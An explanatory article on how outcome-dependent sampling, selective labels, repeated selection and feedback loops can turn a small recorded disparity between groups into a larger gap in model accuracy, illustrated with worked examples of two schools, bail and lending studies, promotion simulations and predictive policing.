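# How changes in sampling can turn a small historical disparity in training data into a large gap in model accuracy

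## Historical disparities, training samples and accuracy by group

Colleges, banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict outcomes such as whether a student will finish a course or a borrower will repay a loan. The models learn from records of earlier people, and the outcomes in those records often differ between groups. A historical disparity is a difference of this kind that exists before anyone chooses records for training, whatever its cause. Even when the disparity is small, a model trained on some of the records can be much less accurate for one group than for another. Accounts differ on what the choice of records contributes to this gap.

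### How a classifier learns from records

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's online textbook on fairness in machine learning, treats it as a function that takes the facts observed about a person (the features) and returns a guess at something not yet known (the outcome). To build one, a developer gathers training examples, each pairing a person's features with a known outcome (the label), and runs a learning algorithm on them.

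If mistakes in either direction count equally, the most accurate rule predicts the outcome for every combination of features in which more than half of people had it, and predicts its absence for the rest. With one or two features, counting is enough to find the share of people who had the outcome in each combination. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, most of them with no records, so the algorithm has to estimate the missing shares from similar cases. The usual theory assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the people on whom the model will be used.

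Those people are the target population. The training sample is the set of records from which the model learns. A sampling change is any change in which records enter that sample, or in what proportions. For example, a school may have lost a year of its archive, and a bank knows about repayment only for the people to whom it lent. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) calls this target population the "use population" and uses "target population" for the pool from which developers draw the data.

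Developers normally hold some records back for testing. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, a team with 1,000 records trains on 600, uses 100 to choose between versions of the model and keeps 300 for the final test. If the 1,000 records are a skewed sample, the 300 share the skew, and a good score on them is weak evidence that the model is accurate for the target population. Comparing accuracy between groups requires outcomes from that population.

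### Two schools

In an invented example, Schools A and B have 1,000 pupils each. At School A 600 pass the final exam and at School B 550 do, so the pass rates are 60% and 55%. A model trained on the complete records predicts whether a pupil will pass, using only the pupil's school. Because more than half the pupils at each school pass, the model predicts "pass" for everyone.

| | School A | School B |
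|---|---|---|
| Passed / failed | 600 / 400 | 550 / 450 |
| Odds of passing | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| Model's prediction | pass | pass |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 0% |

Real systems have also used a school's record, though less crudely. In 2020, when England held no public exams, exam boards calculated grades for A-levels, the exams taken at the end of school. The method combined each school's ranking of its pupils with their earlier attainment and the school's past performance, according to *Grading gaps in summer 2020* by Ofqual, the exams regulator. The Economics Observatory reports that after an outcry, pupils instead received grades based on their schools' assessments.

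The outcome gap is the difference between two groups' rates of an outcome, here 5 percentage points. The accuracy gap is the difference between their shares of correct predictions, also 5 points here. The two gaps can differ. If School B's pass rate had been 45%, the model would have predicted "fail" there and been right 55% of the time. The outcome gap would then have been 15 points, while the accuracy gap would have stayed at 5.

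The odds of passing are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. For the same pass rates, the odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, at School A and 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, at School B. Dividing School A's odds by School B's gives an odds ratio of about 1.23; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds are useful here because selection by outcome affects them more simply than it affects percentages.

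Then there are the two kinds of mistake. Count "pass" as the positive prediction. The false-positive rate is the share of pupils who in fact fail but for whom the model predicts a pass, and the false-negative rate is the share of pupils who in fact pass but for whom it predicts a failure. Both rates are identical at the two schools, and still the model is right less often at School B. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University break overall error down in a way that accounts for this:

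error = (false-positive rate × share who fail) + (false-negative rate × share who pass)

The model's accuracy is 1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.60, or 40%, for School A and 45% for School B. The gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, the share of pupils who pass at each school. Course notes from the University of Toronto list equal rates of positive prediction, equal false-positive rates and equal accuracy as separate definitions of fairness. This model meets the first two definitions but not the third.

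### What overall accuracy conceals

The model is right for 57.5% of pupils across both schools, but its accuracy at each school differs from this figure. Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size, so the model can be inaccurate for a small group with little effect on overall accuracy.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, give figures that show how little it moves. They built a model of the kind colleges use to spot students at risk of not finishing, from 168,550 student records at a college in Ontario, and tested it on 42,138 of them. It was right for about 84%. The test set held 42 students of "unknown" gender, a category in which the college had merged non-binary students, students who declined to answer and missing entries. The published rates imply that the model was right for 29 of the 42, or 69%. Had it been right for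 all of them, overall accuracy would have risen by three hundredths of a percentage point. (Forty-two people is a small number, and McConvey and colleagues themselves advise caution with groups under 100.)

Accuracy can mislead even when it is calculated separately for each group. In the same test, where positive meant "predicted to succeed", the false-positive rate was 56.1% for women and 40.6% for men, while the false-negative rate was 3.4% for women and 6.9% for men. These rates imply that the model was slightly more accurate for women than for men (roughly 85% against 83%). But a false positive here is a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list, and this happened to more than half of the struggling women. A false negative is a student who is doing well but takes up an advising slot. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, so an accuracy gap is hard to interpret without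 the error rates.

### Where a recorded difference comes from

The phrase "biased data" covers several different faults. Suresh and Guttag identify seven and sort them by the stage of the work at which they enter. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise when the data are produced. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones, and learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen differences in performance. Evaluation bias comes from testing a model on data that do not match the people it will serve, and deployment bias comes from using it for a purpose it wasn't intended for. The first three matter most for the two schools.

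Historical bias, in their definition, "arises even if data is perfectly measured and sampled". Suppose School B has been short of teachers for years and fewer of its pupils have learned the material. Even if the archive includes every pupil and every mark is correct, it still reflects those unequal conditions, and it can continue to do so after they change. Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, an interactive article with simulated data, describes a hypothetical college whose sexist culture once lowered women's grades. The culture improves, but a model trained on the old grades still predicts higher marks for men.

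Sampling bias is a fault in how a sample is drawn from a population. Suresh and Guttag class it as representation bias, along with cases where the developers chose the wrong population or where a group is a small part of the right one. In their example, an infectious disease could affect any adult, but medical data exist only for people ill enough to be sent for screening. The equivalent at School B would be an office that keeps the files of pupils who failed and throws out some of the rest.

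Label error is a form of measurement bias. A label is often a proxy for the thing of interest, as a diagnosis is for a disease, and it may be less accurate for one group. If doctors miss a condition more often in women, the records will show too few women with it. Similarly, a harsh marker at School B would make its pass rate too low.

Suresh and Guttag use two hypothetical cases to show why the distinction matters in practice. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves because it previously had too few such examples. A colleague finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He adds many more women's résumés, but the model doesn't improve because the same human assessors rated them, with the same prejudice.

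These categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge, and real cases do not always fit just one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which builds on their taxonomy, classifies Amazon's hiring tool under historical bias because its data accurately recorded a world in which the company hired men. The tool had learned to associate the word "women's" in a résumé with rejection. Yet Suresh and Guttag use a very similar hiring case to illustrate a faulty label. Both readings can be defended, because a hiring record is accurate about who got the job but may be quite wrong about who would have done it well. The same is true of exam marks, since passing the exam and learning the material are different outcomes.

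### What the records leave open

Even before anyone changes the sample, the size of the accuracy gap depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Three different histories could produce School B's recorded pass rate of 55%. In the first, marking is fair and 55% of pupils have earned a pass. In the second, 60% have earned a pass, as at School A, but unfair marking fails one in twelve of them. In the third, only 50% have earned a pass, but lenient marking passes a tenth of the others. The recorded results and the model are the same in all three, but the model's accuracy at predicting who has earned a pass at School B is 55%, 60% or 50% respectively. If School A's marks are sound, the accuracy gap between the schools is therefore 5, 0 or 10 percentage points.

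More records of the same kind would not reveal what produced the disparity. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the general point that measures using only the features, group, prediction and recorded outcome hide the mechanism behind a disparity. The possible mechanisms are also seldom mutually exclusive. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, trace gaps in college grades to unequal access to learning resources, the psychological pressure of negative stereotypes and bias among graders, which can all operate at once.

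Some authors supply the missing information as an assumption. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), historical bias exists where a variable depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". That judgement comes from the analyst's view of the world, and someone who takes the records at face value will see the same difference as legitimate. *How to be fair?* (2024) narrows the possibilities a little by working out mathematically which data sets could have come from a world with equal outcome rates whose labels were later distorted. The method shows that one of its example data sets very probably did not come from such a world, but it can only show that another might have.

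A second, independent measurement can help show whether a disparity in the records reflects bias. *Discrimination in Grading?* (Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) compares two measurements from German schools: standardised tests that markers graded without knowing whose they were, and separate ratings that teachers gave the same pupils by name. Pupils from ethnic minorities tended to score lower on the anonymous tests, but the gap was significantly smaller in the teachers' ratings. The direction of a grading bias therefore can't be assumed, and the teachers' records, used alone, would have understated the gap in test performance. Until this sort of evidence is available, "historical disparity" is a safer term for a difference in the records than "historical bias", because the latter is a claim about its cause.

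So far, the model for the two schools has had complete records. In practice it would train on a sample of them, and there are three views of how that would affect a gap of 5 points. The first is that selection multiplies the disparity, because when records with one outcome are more likely to enter the sample, the odds shift, and a modest shift can move a school's recorded pass rate across one-half, where the prediction flips. The second is that scarcity matters most, because a model with few records from one group relies on coarse patterns, or on patterns from the larger group, and so magnifies a small difference in the data. The third is that sampling has no fixed direction and can just as well hide the disparity or reverse it.

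## The view that selection multiplies the disparity

The first view relies only on outcome-dependent selection, in which a record's chance of entering the sample depends on its outcome. It doesn't require prejudice in the selection, a shortage of data or a fault in the learning algorithm.

### How selection changes the odds

Take the office that keeps the files of pupils who failed and throws out some of the rest. Let *p* be the share of a school's pupils who fail. A failing pupil's file enters the sample with probability *a*, and a passing pupil's file enters it with probability *b*. Bayes' rule turns these chances of entering the sample, given an outcome, into the share of each outcome within the sample:

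P(fail | sampled) = *ap* / [*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)]

P(pass | sampled) = *b*(1 − *p*) / [*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)]

Both fractions have the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second removes it:

odds of failing in the sample = (*a*/*b*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The ratio *a*/*b* is the selection factor, Δ. Sampling failing pupils Δ times as often as passing pupils multiplies the odds of failing by Δ. Only the ratio matters, so an office that keeps all the failing files and 77% of the passing ones shifts the odds about as much as an office that keeps 13% of the failing files and 10% of the passing ones.

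A given Δ shifts a pass rate most when the rate is near 50%, which is also where the prediction flips. With Δ at 1.3, a pass rate of 50% falls to 43.5%, while a pass rate of 95% falls only to 93.6%.

### Selection at both schools

Suppose the office serves both schools, and failing pupils at each are 1.3 times as likely as passing pupils to enter the sample. The odds of passing in the sample fall from 1.50 to 1.15 at School A and from 1.22 to 0.94 at School B, giving pass rates of 53.6% and 48.5%. The model predicts the more common outcome in each school's sample, so it still predicts "pass" at School A but now predicts "fail" at School B.

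Across all 2,000 pupils, the model's accuracy is still 60% at School A. At School B, it is right about the 450 pupils who fail and wrong about the 550 who pass, so its accuracy drops from 55% to 45%. The accuracy gap has tripled from 5 points to 15, although the office applied the same rule to both schools.

Collecting more records in the same way would not help, because School B's pass rate in the sample would only settle closer to 48.5%. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the problem either, because in the selected sample the model classifies 53.6% of pupils correctly at School A and 51.5% at School B, which looks like a gap of only 2 points.

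The effect depends heavily on the size of Δ, however:

| Selection factor (Δ) | Sampled pass rate, A / B | Prediction, A / B | Accuracy on all pupils, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60.0% / 55.0% | pass / pass | 60% / 55% |
| 1.2 | 55.6% / 50.5% | pass / pass | 60% / 55% |
| 1.3 | 53.6% / 48.5% | pass / fail | 60% / 45% |
| 1.6 | 48.4% / 43.3% | fail / fail | 40% / 45% |

Each school's prediction flips when Δ exceeds its original odds of passing. Below 1.22 neither prediction flips, so selection has no effect on accuracy. Between 1.22 and 1.5 only School B's prediction flips. Above 1.5 both flip and the gap reverses, with the model correct for 40% of pupils at School A and 45% at School B. If the office had lost failing files instead of passing ones, both sampled pass rates would have risen and neither prediction would have changed.

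Between the two thresholds, the gap equals School A's pass rate minus School B's failure rate, here 60 − 45, so a smaller historical disparity can produce a larger gap. If 59% of School B's pupils passed, a selection factor of 1.45 would cut the model's accuracy there to 41%, 19 points lower than at School A, even though the schools' pass rates differed by only one point. But only factors between 1.44 and 1.5 would do this. That range narrows as the disparity shrinks, because the factor has to fall between the two schools' odds of passing.

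### Selection at one school

When the office treats both schools alike, it divides both schools' odds of passing by 1.3. The odds ratio between them doesn't change, because the two factors cancel:

(1.50 / 1.3) / (1.22 / 1.3) = 1.50 / 1.22 = 1.23

The outcome gap also barely changes, from 5 points to 5.1. A comparison of the schools in the selected data would show almost exactly the original disparity, even though the model's accuracy gap had tripled.

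Medical researchers have long relied on this property of the odds ratio. In a case-control study, they recruit people with and without a disease in numbers they choose, so the share of sick people in the study doesn't reflect the share in the population. This design doesn't change the odds ratio, which is why *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) uses odds ratios to study causal effects. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the equivalent result for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features to estimate the logarithm of the odds. Sampling by outcome changes only the model's constant term, which shifts by the logarithm of the selection factor. For the two schools, the log odds of passing both fall by 0.26, and the difference between them stays at 0.20. The model therefore learns the correct relation between school and outcome but underestimates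 the pass rate at both schools.

Now suppose the office discards passing files only at School B. School A keeps its odds of 1.50 while School B's fall to 0.94, so the odds ratio rises from 1.23 to 1.60 and the outcome gap in the sample rises to 11.5 points. Accuracy on all pupils is again 60% and 45%. But School A's prediction now never flips, so the gap stays at 15 points for any Δ above 1.22. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) defines this differential sampling bias with the same odds formula.

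*Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021) shows that when sampling rates differ between groups, the constant term in a logistic regression needs a different correction for each group. Giving groups different constants is equivalent to giving them different cut-offs. Applying selection only to School B's files therefore has the same effect as training on complete records and then holding School B's pupils to a stricter standard. The model predicts a pass for a pupil there only if the odds of passing are above 1.3, which is a probability above 56.5%, compared with 50% for a pupil at School A.

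### What better features change

The jump from 5 points to 15 is unusually abrupt because the model's only input is the school, so it gives every School B pupil the same 55% chance of passing. That figure lies between the two cut-offs, 50% and 56.5%, so all 1,000 predictions change together. A model that also used earlier marks and attendance would give pupils a range of probabilities, and only the predictions between the two cut-offs would change.

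Suppose School B has 100 such pupils, with an average pass probability of 53%. Predicting "pass" for them is right 53 times and predicting "fail" is right 47 times, so the flip loses six correct predictions, or 0.6 percentage points of accuracy across the school. If School A has 50 similar pupils under the same selection, it loses 0.3 points. The accuracy gap then changes by only 0.3 points, compared with 10 in the original example. If the model otherwise learns the sampled odds correctly, a selection factor of 1.3 can't reduce a school's accuracy by more than 13 points, because flipping a prediction lowers expected accuracy for that pupil by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the pupil's pass probability, and predictions flip only when *q* is at most 56.5%.

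Error rates change more than accuracy does, because all the flips go in the same direction. Of the 100 pupils at School B whose predictions flip, 53 would have passed and are now predicted to fail. The school has 550 passing pupils, so its false-negative rate rises by 9.6 percentage points. Its false-positive rate falls by about as much, so accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. With good features, then, selection can have little effect on the accuracy gap and still change which pupils are misclassified.

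### Outcomes known only for some people

Sorting files by exam result is an artificial example of selection, which more often comes from earlier decisions. A bank sees repayment only from the people it lent to, a college learns whether applicants graduate only if it admits them, and a court learns whether defendants return only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how this makes predictive models hard to evaluate, since the people with known outcomes are not a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the decision system that the new model is supposed to improve. Medicine has a close equivalent in verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. A diagnostic test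 can look better or worse than it is when only the patients whom doctors select receive a definitive diagnosis.

Whether such decisions shift the odds depends on what the decision-maker knew. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two situations in lending. If a bank based its decisions only on features that the new model also has, then among applicants with the same features, those who would repay and those who would default were equally likely to get a loan. Δ is then 1 for each combination of features, and the recorded odds are correct. But if a loan officer also rejected people because of something the model's features leave out, such as a court judgment, approved applicants will tend to be safer than rejected applicants with the same features. For example, if 80% of applicants with certain features would repay, and the officer approves repayers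 1.3 times as often as defaulters, the recorded repayment rate will be 84%.

Even in the first situation, accuracy measured on approved applicants can differ greatly from accuracy on everyone else. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that approved loans using only the model's features. When the model was evaluated on past approvals, the borrowers it chose had a default rate of about 1.4%; on a representative set of new applicants, the rate was about 21%. The simulation was a hard case, since only 30% of its applicants were good risks. They also used real data from an online lender that had approved some loans at random, which provided a representative group for comparison. There, the typical error in estimating this default rate was 3.6 percentage points. These figures measure overall performance, so they show that selection can distort an evaluation, but not that it distorts it more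 for one group than for another.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) compares groups using 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of all applications but 19.7% of the funded ones, which implies funding rates of about 41% for them and 46% for everyone else. Because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, the researchers simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults from patterns in the real data. They then trained several models and tested them on all applicants and on funded applicants only. The funded-only test underestimated the difference in predicted risk between the two groups for every model, and made some models look more accurate than they were. This is limited evidence about accuracy gaps,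 because the study measures a difference in average scores and uses simulated outcomes. It is consistent with the test on selected pupils, which showed a gap of 2 points when the real gap was 15.

Some fairness measures become meaningless in a selected sample. Equal opportunity, a common one, compares the share of creditworthy people that a lender approves in each group. Among people the lender has already approved, that share is 100% in every group by definition. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the measured disparity is therefore always zero, however many creditworthy people the lender turned away. It also proves that equal accuracy among accepted people does not guarantee equal accuracy in the whole population. The problem has legal consequences because the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy from high-risk systems.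 *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that assessments based only on observed outcomes may misjudge a system's accuracy.

### Corrections that hold only in the sample

A developer who finds a disparity may try to correct the model before using it. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, examine what happens if the correction relies on selected records. They distinguish the people in the training data, whom an earlier policy let in, from the target population. The developer has a score for each person and picks a separate cut-off for each group, so that the model approves the same share of each group's creditworthy people in the training data. They call any inequality that reappears in the target population residual unfairness.

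Kallus and Zhou's explanation is that earlier decision-makers gave one group more benefit of the doubt. Suppose a bank lent to creditworthy people in one group even when their scores were middling, but in the other group lent mostly to those with high scores. In the bank's records, creditworthy members of the second group mostly have high scores, so a high cut-off still approves most of them. Among all applicants, however, many creditworthy members of that group have middling scores, and the same cut-off rejects them. Kallus and Zhou prove that the correction leaves the second group at a disadvantage under such conditions. The result also holds if the bank screened both groups strictly, but one more strictly than the other across the relevant range of scores.

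Kallus and Zhou illustrate this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, split equally between a privileged and an underprivileged group. The number of bank accounts and the number of missed payments determine each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank approves each applicant with that probability. The underprivileged group has fewer accounts and more missed payments on average, so the bank rejects more of its members. Kallus and Zhou then set the cut-offs to equalise approval rates among creditworthy people in the approved records. When they apply the corrected model to all applicants, it approves a smaller share of creditworthy people in the underprivileged group than in the privileged group, for any equalised rate between 58% and 95%.

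Kallus and Zhou's real-world example is New York's stop, question and frisk policy, under which police could stop people in public on reasonable suspicion, question them and sometimes search them. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops turned up no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find nothing. They treated the model as a tool for choosing whom to stop, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted the same share of innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated its error rates for the city's population by giving more weight to stops from combinations of precinct and race that were underrepresented in the police records.

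| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, stop records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, city population (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A stricter correction, which equalised both kinds of error, left a similar but smaller disparity. It affected 15% of innocent white people and 17% to 22% of innocent people in the other groups.

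Kallus and Zhou's estimates for the city depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, every other variable in the model had the same distribution among residents as among the people stopped. They had to assume this because police have no records of the people they did not stop. The assumption covers even the officers' recorded reasons for suspicion, which are hard to imagine for someone who was just walking past. The estimates are therefore better evidence that a correction can fail outside its sample than of exactly how badly this one would have failed.

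The mechanism also differs from the one at the two schools. Kallus and Zhou mostly assume that selection depends on features available to the model, so a model with enough data would still learn the right probability for each person. But selection changes the mix of people, which changes the error rates that the developer measures and tries to equalise. Selection by group alone does not distort those rates, so an equal-opportunity correction would remain valid if the office lost half of School B's files at random. Selection also need not favour the group that was better off before. In credit-card data, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes and found that the correction then disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, it disadvantaged older people.

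### A case where selection explained little of the gap

Researchers can seldom measure how much of a disparity comes from selection, because doing so requires the missing outcomes. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimates those outcomes for defendants arraigned in New York's bail courts between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. Researchers can see whether a defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new offence only if a judge released that defendant. But the courts assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released 85% of defendants or more. Arnold and colleagues could therefore compare stricter judges with more lenient ones to estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone.

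A conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Correcting only for selection reduced the model's mean squared error, which measures how far its scores fall from the actual outcomes, by about 12.5%. Selection had therefore been making the model less accurate, but correcting for it hardly changed the racial difference in scores.

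Most of that difference came from the features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and the model gave weight to convictions. When Arnold and colleagues removed such differences from the features, the disparity in scores became small and statistically insignificant, even in a version that used only released defendants and did not account for selection.

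This is a serious problem for the claim that selection is the main cause, though it may be consistent with the odds rule. If release depended on the outcome to about the same degree in both groups, selection would have shifted everyone's log odds by a similar amount and left the difference between the groups roughly unchanged. Selection could then widen an accuracy gap only if the shift moved more people across the cut-off in one group than in the other, as it did at School B.

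## How strict or repeated selection makes small differences grow

In the New York bail data, selection happened only once and was mild, since judges released roughly three in four defendants. Employers, universities and police forces often select much more strictly, or select again from people they have already selected. Either practice can turn a small difference between groups into a large one.

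### A stricter cut-off

Suppose two groups of equal size take a test. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but one group's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher. The two curves overlap almost completely. A cut-off at the higher group's average passes 50% of that group and 46% of the other.

| Higher group passing | Lower group passing | Ratio | Gap in points | Lower group's share of those passing |
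|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 1.09 | 4.0 | 47.9% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.20 | 1.6 | 45.5% |
| 1% | 0.76% | 1.31 | 0.24 | 43.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.071% | 1.41 | 0.03 | 41.6% |

The ratio rises because a bell curve falls proportionally faster the further it is from its centre, and the lower group's centre is further from any high cut-off. At a score *x* standard deviations above the higher group's average, the higher group's curve is e^(0.1*x* + 0.005) times as tall as the lower group's, which is about 1.005 at the average and 1.27 at the 1% cut-off. This height ratio keeps rising beyond the cut-off, so the ratio for everyone who passes is higher, at 1.31.

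Meanwhile the gap in percentage points shrinks almost to zero, so whether the disparity has grown depends on the measure. It also depends on how spread out each group's scores are. If two groups had the same average but one had a 10% larger standard deviation, a cut-off that passed 1% of the group with the smaller spread would pass 1.7% of the other, a bigger ratio than the difference in averages produces.

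These figures show differences in selection, not in model accuracy. At the 1% cut-off, a model that predicted failure for everyone would be right for 99.0% of the higher group and 99.2% of the lower group. The risk to accuracy comes later, if another model is trained on the people who passed, because the lower group makes up a smaller share of them as the cut-off rises.

### Several rounds

If 10,000 people from each group go through five rounds of selection, with pass rates of 50% and 46% in every round, 5,000 and 4,600 remain after the first round and about 313 and 206 after the fifth. Each round multiplies the ratio between the groups by about 1.09, so it reaches 1.52 after five rounds. The lower group's share of those remaining falls by about two percentage points a round, from 50% to 40%.

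This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change a person's chance of passing the next, which is seldom true. If all five rounds used the same test scores and the same cut-off, everyone who passed the first would pass the rest, and the lower group's share would stay at 47.9%. If the cut-off on those scores rose each round until 3.1% of the higher group remained, as in the independent case, the lower group's share would end at 44.3%. After the first round removes low scorers from both groups, the averages of those who remain differ by only 0.035 standard deviations, so later rounds have a smaller difference to act on.

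Dependence between rounds can also widen the gap faster. If selectors took the lower group's shrinking numbers as a sign of lower ability, so that its pass rate fell by one point a round, from 46% to 42%, its final share would be 34.5%.

Repeated selection affects accuracy more directly when it acts on the outcome itself. Suppose the office that keeps the two schools' exam files discards some every year, and each time a failing pupil's file is 1.05 times as likely to be kept as a passing pupil's. Each clear-out changes the mix of files only slightly, but the selection factors multiply. After four years the combined factor is 1.216, just below School B's odds of passing (1.222), and the model still predicts "pass" at both schools. The fifth clear-out raises the factor to 1.276, which flips School B's prediction to "fail" and widens the accuracy gap from 5 points to 15. The gap stays there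 until the ninth year, when School A's prediction flips too.

### A simulated career ladder

The standard illustration of repeated selection is Martell, Lane and Emrich's 1996 simulation of promotion in a pyramid-shaped company. The company had eight levels, each of which started with equal numbers of men and women. As people left, the best-rated employees from the level below replaced them. Men had a small advantage that accounted for 1% of the variability in promotion. After many rounds, the top level was 65% male. Valian (2005) cites this result in *Beyond Gender Schemas* to argue that minor disadvantages accumulate over a career.

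A gender bias that explains 1% of the variance in ratings is larger than it sounds. If the groups are equally large, it puts men's average rating about 0.2 standard deviations above women's, twice the gap in the test example. With that gap, a single cut-off so strict that only 0.5% of men passed would produce a group that is about 64% men, almost the same mix as the ladder produces.

Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, extended the model to companies with between 757 and 27,531 managers. Smaller companies tended to keep more women in their upper levels, partly because there were fewer competitions between the bottom and the top. The lowest level became more than half female because women waited there longer. Yet even with a 5% bias, the proportion of women in the upper levels stayed above the researchers' target of 17%. Other features of the company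 could matter more. Even with no bias in ratings, dividing jobs into line jobs, which run the main business, and staff jobs, which support it, cut the share of female chief executives to between 25% and 30%. Adding the 5% bias reduced it to 5% in the large company and 10% in the small one.

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the original simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* and found that the male advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. The advantage also requires a constant difference in average ratings, an equal spread of ratings among men and women, and a low, constant rate of random departures. When they varied the spread, it could have a larger cumulative effect than the difference in averages, as in the test example.

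These simulations track who reaches the top and contain no predictive model, so they don't measure an accuracy gap. But they show how a model's training data could become skewed. If a company started with a workforce that was half female and later trained a model on its senior managers' records, women could make up just 35% of the people in the data.

### Patrols that produce their own records

In a feedback loop, a model's predictions help determine which records its next version learns from. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse this problem in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Their simplest version has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls:

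1. The urn holds one colour of ball for each area, and the mix represents the crime recorded so far.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was.

If police record crime only in the area they patrol, an area's chance of producing a new record is its chance of being patrolled multiplied by its crime rate. When police patrol one of two areas 90% of the time and crime is equally common in both, nine out of ten new records will come from that area. The records then seem to justify the patrols, although they mostly reflect where police went.

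Ensign and colleagues show that when the crime rates are equal, the urn settles on a random split whose probabilities depend only on the balls it started with. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. When the rates differ, even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second area ends up with 100% of patrols, whereas allocating them in proportion to crime would give it 52.4%.

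The gap can take a very long time to grow. On the urn's average path, when the first area's records grow by some factor, the second area's grow by that factor raised to the power 1.1. Starting from ten balls of each colour, it would take about 290,000 patrols across the two areas for the second to have twice as many balls as the first, which is nearly 800 years at one patrol a day. Over any realistic period, lucky finds in the early months would usually affect the split more than the difference in crime rates would.

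The loop runs faster if the rates are further apart or old records lose their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed per round. Allocating officers in proportion to those rates would have sent 56.7% of them to the first area. When the simulation used only crimes that police discovered, it converged on sending every officer there.

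Their correction is to discard recorded crimes from each area in proportion to how often police patrol it. If patrols go to one area 90% of the time, the developer drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the ratio of kept records is 0.9 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.9, or one to one. If the rates differ, the patrol shares still cancel, so the ratio of kept records equals the ratio of the crime rates. A developer could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from areas where a patrol was more likely, a standard method in survey statistics.

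Because the correction only filters the incoming records, it can work without changes to the software. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used at the time. They simulated one year of patrols 300 times. The uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the estimated crime rates. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right split.

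The method relies on officers discovering crimes at a rate that matches the true crime rate wherever they go. If they search more aggressively in one area, dropping records in proportion to visits will not remove that difference. The study measures police allocation and estimated crime rates, but it does not test whether a model makes more mistakes about the residents of one area than about those of the other.

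### Models trained on their own output

Language models can create a similar loop when their own output enters later training data. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists this feedback among four mechanisms that recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested it directly in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* and measured accuracy by gender.

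Proskurina and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training. In one version of the experiment, it continued the opening of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples. The researchers also compared training the same model round after round with starting again each time from an earlier version.

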